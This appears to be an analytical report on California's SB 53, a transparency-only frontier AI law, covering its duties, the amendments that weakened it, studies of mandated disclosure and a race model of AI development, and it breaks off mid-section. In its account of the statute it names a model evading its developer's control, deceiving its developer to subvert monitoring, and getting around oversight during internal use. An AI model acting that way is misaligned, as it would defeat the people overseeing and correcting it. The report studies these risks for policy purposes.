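# Does transparency-only AI regulation give false reassurance? The objections, tested on California's SB 53

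## What SB 53 requires and what was removed before it passed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, regulates developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review's summary. It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law requires developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from retaliating against employees who raise an alarm. It is a transparency-only law because it sets no level of safety that a model must reach and requires no official approval before a company trains or releases one.

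Critics object to transparency-only laws for reasons that partly contradict each other. Pessimists about AI risk hold that disclosure laws legitimize a race for more capable systems and do nothing to limit it (the racing objection). A company can describe a danger accurately, publish the description on time and keep building. Accountability advocates hold that nobody can enforce safety rules that companies write for themselves (the accountability objection). A company can make promises too loose to break, and a pure disclosure law requires no outside check. Industry critics hold that the paperwork costs money and adds no safety (the cost objection). In a joint letter that appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained of needlessly frequent reports and of "a $1 million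 fine for a possible paperwork error".

### Four regulatory tools

A government worried about a dangerous product can make the manufacturer disclose what it knows, have an outsider verify the manufacturer's claims, set a minimum standard, or withhold approval until the product passes. It can also make somebody pay after the product does harm.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had commissioned from academics, reviews older industries where most of these tools were used. The one-line health warning that Congress put on cigarette packs in 1966 was disclosure. A building code that caps the height of a stair at 7.5 inches is a minimum standard, and the toxicity studies that regulators weigh for a pesticide are part of an approval process. Tobacco companies faced liability in a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 to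 $240 billion over its first 25 years. The energy industry lacked verification. Oil companies modeled global warming well from the 1960s to the 1980s but told the public that the science was uncertain, and no independent assessor checked what they said in public against their own research.

SB 53 is almost wholly a disclosure law. The two exceptions are that a large developer must comply with the safety document it publishes and that no developer may lie about catastrophic risk. A large developer must write about outside verification but need not obtain it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the bill prescribes no minimum standards and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Fines apply to breaches of the act, whether or not they cause harm. The act leaves existing remedies alone, so an injured person keeps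 any claims she has under ordinary liability law.

### The duties in the enacted text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as Newsom signed it, applies to frontier developers, but most of its duties fall only on large ones. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

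Nearly all of SB 53's requirements depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased hiring software or harm that builds up through thousands of small incidents.

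The central document is the **frontier AI framework**. A large developer must write one, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, among them:

- the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, and the mitigations it then applies
- its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy)
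- its response to critical safety incidents
- the risks from using a model inside the company, including a model that gets around oversight

SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each subject. On a plain reading, a company that hires no third parties could comply by saying so. A developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

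SB 53 requires developers to publish a **transparency report** for each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than the model's release. A smaller developer only has to list its website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. The report can be part of a system card, the technical document that developers already publish alongside a model. The requirement applies only when a model is released, so a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps for its own use.

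Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Incident reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES). Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

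- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

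California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must review reports from developers and may review reports from members of the public. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report containing only anonymized and aggregated information.

Large developers also send OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months unless they notify OES in writing that they have chosen "another reasonable schedule". These summaries are confidential too.

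The whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or is violating the act, the company may not prevent them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior, or retaliate against them for doing so. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower statute. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

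SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about their management of that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the whistleblowing.

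### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. It used all four tools and covered models that took 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have needed a safety protocol before training began, including the ability to shut the whole system down. The bill would have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required developers to retain a third-party auditor, publish redacted records, and give the Attorney General access to the full versions. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and set auditing standards.

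If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a year to the day before he signed SB 53. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a bill confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He was objecting to the bill's scope, though people now quote the phrase against disclosure laws. He also called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and "severe consequences for bad actors" that were clear and enforceable.

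By that measure SB 53 is hardly an improvement. It keeps the computing threshold and, for most duties, adds a test of the company's revenue, which doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The trade groups made this point in their letter, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model and quoting the California Report's caution against thresholds based on developer size. The California Legislature partly concedes the point in the act's findings, which state that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may be needed then.

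After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to work out an approach to regulation. Their group published the California Report in June 2025. It made the general case for starting with transparency but did not endorse any bill.

That case begins with developers, who know the most about what their models can do and how they might fail but share little of it. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on their disclosures. The average score was 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for the effects of models once in use. Without this information, a government cannot tell whether it needs stricter rules or which company to target with a small enforcement budget. Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure is also fairly cheap, because companies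 already produce much of the material for their own purposes.

When Anthropic, one of the developers the act covers, supported the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalize what it and several rivals already did. Without them, it argued, developers could face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete. If that is right, the requirements have a real but modest benefit, because they keep existing practice from slipping but do not by themselves improve it.

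The California Report only partly supports SB 53, the law that followed it. Bommasani and colleagues write that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing the tobacco companies, which muddied public understanding even though the evidence against smoking was available. They add that developers do not fully understand their own technology, so even honest disclosures have gaps, and they want outside evaluators because such evaluators are numerous, varied and independent. They claim that openness can turn a "race to the bottom" on safety into a "race to the top" when disclosure is "coupled with third-party verification", which SB 53 does not require.

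They also address the charge of "transparency washing", which they define as the futile pursuit of transparency without more substantive change. They reply that public documents give journalists, researchers, civil society and governments something to act on, and that a concrete plan for using the information helps turn it into progress. This is plausible, but it depends on what other people do after publication. SB 53's annual reports to the Legislature are part of such a plan, though nothing in the act obliges the Legislature to respond. The act's findings state that the Legislature intends "to create more transparency", but that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

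### What the September 2025 amendments took out

SB 53 was itself a stronger bill until its last weeks. Wiener amended it on 5 September 2025, in order, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained six days later, to address the concerns of opponents. By LegiScan's *CA SB53*, the Senate agreed to the Assembly's version on 13 September by 29 votes to 8. The main changes, from the committee's list:

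| Subject | Before the amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Updating which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends, Legislature decides |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
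| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| False or misleading statements | No good-faith exemption | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable |
| Critical safety incidents | Some kinds counted without actual harm | Those kinds count only if harm results |

Removing the audits, which would have checked compliance with the act, departs furthest from the California Report. The committee remarked that the audit clause had matched the report's emphasis on independent evaluation. The change for contractors also affects independent evaluation, because outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) often work on contract. As a result, some of the few outsiders who examine a model closely have no protection under the act if they speak up.

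Moving internal-use assessments out of public view has a security rationale, since a detailed account of a model's dangers could help an attacker. But it also hides the stage at which, in the committee's words, "the most serious risks may emerge". Without the Attorney General's rulemaking power, only legislators can change the 10^26 threshold, even though the committee expected dangerous models to need less computing as training becomes more efficient. Cities and counties cannot set their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk either, because another September change overrides them.

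At the time of the hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce and the other industry groups that signed with it acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill unless it changed further. Among other things, they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

Because the bill changed so late, some published explainers misstate the enacted law in ways that make it look stronger than it is. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives the maximum fine as $10 million for repeated violations, but the enacted figure is $1 million. It also says that incidents must be disclosed to the public after the authorities hear of them, when incident reports are in fact exempt from public records requests. MultiState (2025) lists contractors among the protected whistleblowers, though the enacted law does not protect them.

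California has since taken a different approach to the missing audits. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* treats SB 53 as existing law and mentions no change to its duties. This is weak evidence that the duties are unchanged. Newsom had signed 22 major privacy and AI bills by the end of that month, according to the National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026), and a short news story could easily omit an amendment in one of them. Anyone applying the act will need the current code, from section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code onward, rather than the 2025 bill.

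## Deciding when reassurance from disclosure is false

Reassurance from a disclosure is false when it makes people more confident than they have reason to be. SB 53 gives false reassurance if it raises confidence in AI developers by more than the act warrants. The objection is wrong if the new documents don't make people more confident, or if they justify whatever confidence people gain from them.

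The act could justify greater confidence in two ways. It may make developers more careful, which would make everyone somewhat safer even if nobody read the disclosures. Or it may help outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented, to show the arithmetic. Suppose that half of all large frontier developers are careful and half are careless, and that an outsider cannot tell which is which. Her belief that any one of them is careful starts at 50%. When she sees a new piece of evidence, Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

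(0.5 × *a*) / (0.5 × *a* + 0.5 × *b*)

Here *a* is the share of careful developers who would produce that evidence, and *b* is the share of careless ones who would.

SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework. If careful and careless developers can all publish a compliant one, *a* and *b* are both 1 and her belief should stay at 50%. If she moves to 65% just because a framework exists, she is 15 points too confident.

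Suppose that an auditor inspects each developer, and that 95% of careful developers pass but so do 40% of careless ones. A pass should raise her belief that a developer is careful from 50% to 0.475/0.675, or about 70%. A failure should cut it to about 8%. Even a fairly lax audit is therefore informative, but it can give false reassurance, since a person who takes a pass as proof of care is about 30 percentage points too confident.

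Frameworks differ. Suppose that 60% of careful developers, but only 20% of careless ones, name specific test results that would stop a release. A framework that names them should raise her belief that the developer is careful to 75%, and a vague one should lower it to 33%. On these figures, she learns a good deal from reading the documents but nothing from only hearing that they exist. Whether real frameworks differ in this way is an empirical question, which this report returns to when it discusses studies of what companies have written.

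A mandate can also weaken an existing signal. Suppose half of developers are careful, and that 80% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones publish frameworks voluntarily. A published framework then implies a 67% chance that its developer is careful. Once the law compels everyone to publish, that chance falls to 50%, the same as before seeing the document. Several developers published such documents before SB 53, so anyone who still gives a company credit for having one is relying on an outdated inference.

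This analysis leaves out any effect the act has on developers' conduct. If the law turned one careless developer in five into a careful one, the share of careful developers would rise from 50% to 60%, and a ten-point gain in confidence would be justified.

### How people react to a disclosed conflict of interest

A company that reports on the safety of its own product has a stake in what the report says. Psychologists have studied what happens when people have to disclose a conflict of interest like this. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), the usual citation, argues that disclosure can leave people worse off than silence would. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

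In the experiment, 147 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates were either estimators, who guessed the value of six jars of coins, or advisors, who helped them. An advisor examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, up to $5 for one within 50 cents of the true value. Some advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. Estimators advised by one group of these conflicted advisors saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion, explaining how the advisor was paid. Those advised by another group were not told. All advisors also recorded a private best estimate and earned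 a bonus if it was accurate, so the experimenters could measure how much each one exaggerated.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus advisor's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
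| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and his coauthors suggested that an advisor may inflate his advice because he expects the listener to discount it (strategic exaggeration), and may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned (moral licensing). With disclosure, estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had gone up by $4.

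The evidence is stronger for advisors than for estimators. Estimators' extra discounting was not statistically significant, and the fall in their pay just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). Cain also acknowledges that the students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess toward the truth. Under disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly the true average of $18.16, but estimators earned less because their individual guesses were further off.

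Cain reports a second experiment that avoided this problem, in which 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses. Each advisor stayed with the same estimator for all four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those who had to disclose their conflict $255,394. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate.

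A later direct replication using house prices again found that advisors gave more biased advice when they disclosed. It found that disclosure had little or no effect on how much advisees discounted the advice or how accurate they were. But when the data were pooled with the original data, advisees still ended up with less money under disclosure.

Other experiments got different results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found deceptive advice and mistrust equally common with and without disclosure. Their advisors did not find deception more acceptable after a warning. In an experiment on financial advice, disclosing a conflict cost the advisor money and did not harm the client. The moral-licensing explanation also has a wider problem, because several large replications of that effect found nothing, or much less than the earlier literature,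 as Kuper and Bott note in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* However, Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used the coin-jar task again with advisors who had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse.

Cain and Banker (2020) try to explain the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* They review three sets of experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. One gave advisees feedback and let advisors build a reputation, another let advisees punish bad advice, and the third invoked medical norms of putting the patient first. Cain and Banker argue that in all three, the advisor knew the truth precisely enough that bad advice was a plain lie, often one that others could identify. Real professionals mostly work in gray areas, where a biased advisor can sincerely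 believe his recommendation and nobody can prove otherwise.

Cain is defending his own findings, so readers may doubt his view that the favorable experiments are unrealistic. But the pattern is useful even if he is wrong about that. Disclosure seems to discipline people when somebody can catch them in a false statement and penalize them for it.

Outsiders can check some of what SB 53 makes public. If a developer reports that a model cannot help with a certain kind of cyberattack, outside researchers can test the released model and embarrass the company if the claim is false. A statement that the company "takes appropriate steps" to manage the risks of internal use is closer to the gray area. The law deliberately doesn't penalize statements in that gray area, because it exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

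The coin-jar experiments apply only partly to SB 53. The note under the advisor's suggestion was a warning, and the experiments tested whether people heeded it. A safety framework is mostly a description of good practice, which might make readers trust the company more. An experiment in *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) is closer to SB 53. Taha and Petrocelli suspected that people read an admission of a conflict as a sign of honesty, which would defeat its purpose. When advisors also had to reveal that the law required the admission, people discounted the advice more. People who read a required admission as a sign of honesty are applying the out-of-date rule from the worked example. A line at the top of each framework could correct this by telling readers that the law requires every large developer to publish one and that no regulator has approved it.

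Such a line might not be enough. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, he and Moore showed 112 students figures that were 50% too high or too low, then asked them to estimate the true values, such as the population of the United States. Some students learned that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up or down, others learned that it was random, and others read a vague warning like those brokers print. The figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

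### What older disclosure laws achieved

Restaurant hygiene grades are the classic example of disclosure working outside the laboratory. In January 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County began posting a letter grade from their last health inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that afterwards inspection scores rose, diners began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

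The finding that illness fell has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced it from the original five years of data, then extended the series to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer series showed that Southern California had a severe salmonella outbreak just before the grades were introduced, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same improvement when they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading policy. The effect disappeared when they used better comparisons. They did not reexamine the findings on inspection scores and diners.

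Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stood by their conclusion but conceded that the decline in Los Angeles was insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading may have spilled over to neighboring counties. That is possible, but it does not explain why the decline began before grading did.

The dispute bears on SB 53 because people, often officials, had more confidence in a disclosure law than the evidence supported. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the 2003 study, and Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators cited the study's illness result in 61% of the enactment debates they identified.

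Other evidence from restaurants is more favorable to disclosure. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a project with Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A pop-up alert for the restaurants with the worst scores cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to receive another. So disclosure can change behavior when it is blunt and people see it when they are choosing. But the scores can also become less reliable. The Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence that Los Angeles inspectors grew more lenient over time, along with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

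Restaurant grades, though, come from a public inspector who visits the kitchen and checks it against a health code. The restaurant then has to display the grade. Even if the 20% figure had held up, it would be an argument for publishing the results of inspections. SB 53 has no inspector and instead requires large AI developers to publish their own descriptions of how they approach safety.

Nutrition labels come closer, because food companies write their own. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use them as a cautionary tale in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. Their co-authors include Bommasani, one of the lead writers of the California Report, and Ho of the restaurant study. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained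 only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Companies also respond to disclosure rules in ways nobody intended. After labels had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company faces less risk from declaring too much than too little.

Shen and colleagues are writing about laws on training data, chiefly California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of the datasets they used. They describe three fallacies, each a gap between what such a law promises and what it delivers:

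- **The specification gap** is a mismatch between a law's goal and the information it demands. A general statement that a dataset contains copyrighted work doesn't tell a novelist whether the developer used her book.
- **The enforcement gap** is the lack of anyone able to make companies disclose, and disclose truthfully. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and penalties under the statute that prosecutors would probably use are at most $2,500 per violation.
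- **The impact gap** lies between accurate information and any change in what companies do. Readers may not understand the disclosure, or may have no better product to switch to.

SB 53 does better than AB 2013 on enforcement, at least on paper, because it names the Attorney General as enforcer and allows fines of up to $1 million. It is mixed on specification. A summary of risk assessments is relevant to catastrophic risk, but a reader who wants to judge the quality of the assessments would need the tests themselves, and perhaps access to the model. The impact gap looks widest, because disclosure laws usually rely on consumer pressure, and customers have little reason to apply it here. Diners can protect themselves by avoiding a dirty restaurant, but customers who drop a careless AI developer remain exposed to almost all of the catastrophic risk it creates, since an engineered pathogen could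 still infect them.

This matters for the most developed theory of when disclosure works, in *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. They studied 18 disclosure policies and, according to Shen and colleagues, found that such policies were often ineffective or counterproductive because the information was poor or disclosers found loopholes. In their theory, a policy succeeds when the information changes what users do and the users' response pushes disclosers in the direction the law intended. This requires information that suits its users and a system that lasts. Restaurant grades were the model case because they are simple and reach people when they are deciding where to eat. Ho and colleagues point out that this part of the theory rested entirely on the Los Angeles evidence, so the example is now weaker than when the book appeared. The theory's steps still make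 sense as a checklist.

The likely users of SB 53's disclosures are intermediaries and institutions rather than consumers. Shen and colleagues recommend writing data disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can understand technical material and pass on what matters. For catastrophic risk, the audience would also include legislators, insurers and other governments, who can act on a danger that no customer can avoid alone. These users would benefit from a common format, which Shen and colleagues also recommend, but SB 53 leaves the format to each company.

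Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the general case against mandated disclosure, which they have called a "spectacular failure". They argue that most people neither understand nor use the large amount of information that such laws release. Shen and colleagues give the example of US federal home loans, whose 50 forms overwhelm borrowers without curbing predatory lending. This objection is strong against a privacy notice or a loan form, which every customer is supposed to read, but weaker against a document for a few hundred specialists. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once praised the Los Angeles grades as an emblem of simplification, though they later doubted the size of the health effect.

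The other evidence Ho and colleagues review is mixed. Report cards steered patients toward better nursing homes, but only slightly. Report cards for heart surgery reduced social welfare because of how hospitals selected patients. AI developers can be similarly selective, since SB 53 lets them choose which tests to run and report.

California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010, which is built much like SB 53, requires retailers and manufacturers to disclose their standards on slavery and trafficking among suppliers. Shen and colleagues compare it with the federal Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bars imports of goods made in China wholly or partly by forced labor. A company can satisfy the California act with an accurate statement, but compliance with the federal act depends on how the goods were made. Counting published statements would measure compliance with the California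 act but reveal almost nothing about forced labor, and counting frontier AI frameworks would reveal just as little about AI safety.

### The Stanford essay's analogies

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* uses this kind of history against SB 53. It argues that disclosure would not have prevented Chernobyl but would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight". As evidence, it says that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements have not halted ecological decline, and nutrition labels have not solved obesity.

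These analogies prove very little. A problem can persist even if a law against it had some effect. To judge the effect, we would need to know how bad the crash, the damage or the obesity would have been without disclosure. The Los Angeles dispute shows how hard that is to establish. Even with admissions records for every county, changing the comparison group overturned the answer. The essay also cites only failures and leaves out cases such as the Yelp alerts. The FDA's record of inaccurate labels would have supported its argument better than obesity does.

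The essay then scores SB 53 against four principles from a list of 37, for an average of 1.75 out of 5. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, a companion table, rates ten principles on a different scale. Both measure how well the act covers a set of desired principles, not how much safer it makes people. The lowest of the essay's four scores is for data stewardship, which the act barely addresses because its subject is catastrophic incidents. The essay also understates what the act does by describing whistleblower protection and incident reports as its only accountability measures. The act also requires large developers to comply with their frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

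The essay's more careful claim, that disclosure works only alongside enforcement and performance standards, is too strong, because disclosure on Yelp worked without imposing a new standard on anybody. But the restaurants' scores did depend on a health code and inspectors, and in the laboratory disclosure worked best when lying had consequences. The essay is also right that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, which is why a careless developer in the worked example can publish as readily as a careful one.

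### Measuring public confidence

The essay's "appearance of regulatory oversight" and Newsom's earlier "false sense of security" are both claims about what people believe, but neither document includes measurements of those beliefs. We also can't assume that people treat an official-looking disclosure as a seal of approval. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, wrote that little was known about what consumers learn from regulators' ratings, a much older and more familiar form of disclosure.

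An experiment could measure false reassurance fairly cheaply. Researchers would ask a random sample of people how likely it is that a given developer manages catastrophic risk carefully. A second sample would answer the same question after reading that the developer has published a framework under SB 53. A third would also learn that every large developer must publish one and that no official checks whether the practices are good enough. If the second sample gave much higher estimates than the first, and the third gave lower estimates than the second, people would be reading compliance as a sign of care. The researchers would still need to estimate how far the act had improved developers' conduct, because some of the added confidence would be justified by that improvement.

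The survey should include legislators and their staff as well as the public. Most Californians have probably never heard of SB 53, and whether they feel reassured does not determine policy. Cain and Banker argue that perhaps the most consequential danger of disclosure is that people rely on it instead of reducing the underlying conflict of interest. For SB 53, the equivalent would be a legislature that considers frontier AI dealt with and moves on to other issues. A useful survey would therefore also measure support for mandatory audits or minimum standards, and test whether reading about the act lowers that support.

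California adopted a framework for independent AI audits within a year of signing SB 53, which is slight evidence that the law didn't make the state complacent. But California is only one state, and nobody can observe whether stronger rules would have come sooner had SB 53 failed.

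## Checking whether disclosure limits the race between developers

The racing objection would survive even if everyone understood SB 53's documents perfectly, because it concerns what developers build rather than what people believe about them. It has four steps:

1. The danger comes from building ever more capable AI, and secrecy about the work is a side issue.
2. SB 53 permits any training run or release, provided the developer does the paperwork.
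3. Developers can then cite their compliance as proof that they are responsible.
4. Having passed a disclosure law, politicians have less will left to pass limits.

The claim about paperwork is nearly right. The act can delay a release only if the developer's own framework promises to withhold a model that crosses some danger threshold, and the developer can make that promise weak.

### Who makes the objection

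The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues that building advanced AI is itself the danger. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They use "Light-Touch" for the present arrangement, in which the US government mostly leaves AI companies alone, and consider it "extremely unsafe". They rate its risks of misuse and loss of control as high and list corporate racing among its drawbacks. They would prefer a worldwide halt to frontier AI until the field has good reason to think it can safely resume, which they say could take decades.

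Barnett and Scher were judging light regulation in general, and they wrote in May 2025, before SB 53 took its final form. But a California Assembly analysis described the bill in nearly the same words, as taking a "very light-touch approach".

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and the ratings depend on how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to give an AI system goals compatible with human survival. If developers could solve alignment with a few more months of care, public pressure to be careful might be enough. If it takes decades, a published framework does not give them nearly enough time. Barnett and Scher also point out that developers need to move slowly to notice safety problems as well as to solve them. A developer in a hurry could therefore publish an honest report that omits dangers it missed by moving too fast.

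They still see some value in disclosure. Their options for reducing corporate racing include having companies discuss misalignment publicly and with the government, and their halt would require governments to monitor who is developing what. Secrecy also matters if it makes the race harder to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which then hinders public debate about the risks.

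Some people who want much stronger rules still backed SB 53. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025) spoke for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. He applauded Newsom for signing the act and called it "a landmark moment", but said more work remained. The institute kept asking for limits, and in September 2026 its director of policy, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones.

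The forum post *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* favors an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, one of the most pessimistic positions in the debate. It still supports SB 53, because backing the bill did not crowd out a stronger one. The post concedes that requiring companies to publish and follow a framework may lead them to write toothless ones, and that advocates of a global halt may confuse people by also endorsing a transparency law.

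So a pessimist can believe that building AI is the danger, and that SB 53 doesn't limit it, and still support the act. To show that passing it was a mistake, critics would have to defend their claims about legitimacy and political will, or give some evidence that disclosure makes the race worse.

### How information changes a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a formal argument that disclosure makes a race worse. It models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

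A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and notes its assumption that a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams at full enmity have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and both know this. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it will give up almost all its precautions if that would win the race. The stronger team can therefore maintain a safety level only as high as its lead, 0.2, and still win, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, the stronger team could maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

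Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: teams know nothing about anyone's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Solving the model for two teams at full enmity gives these average chances of disaster:

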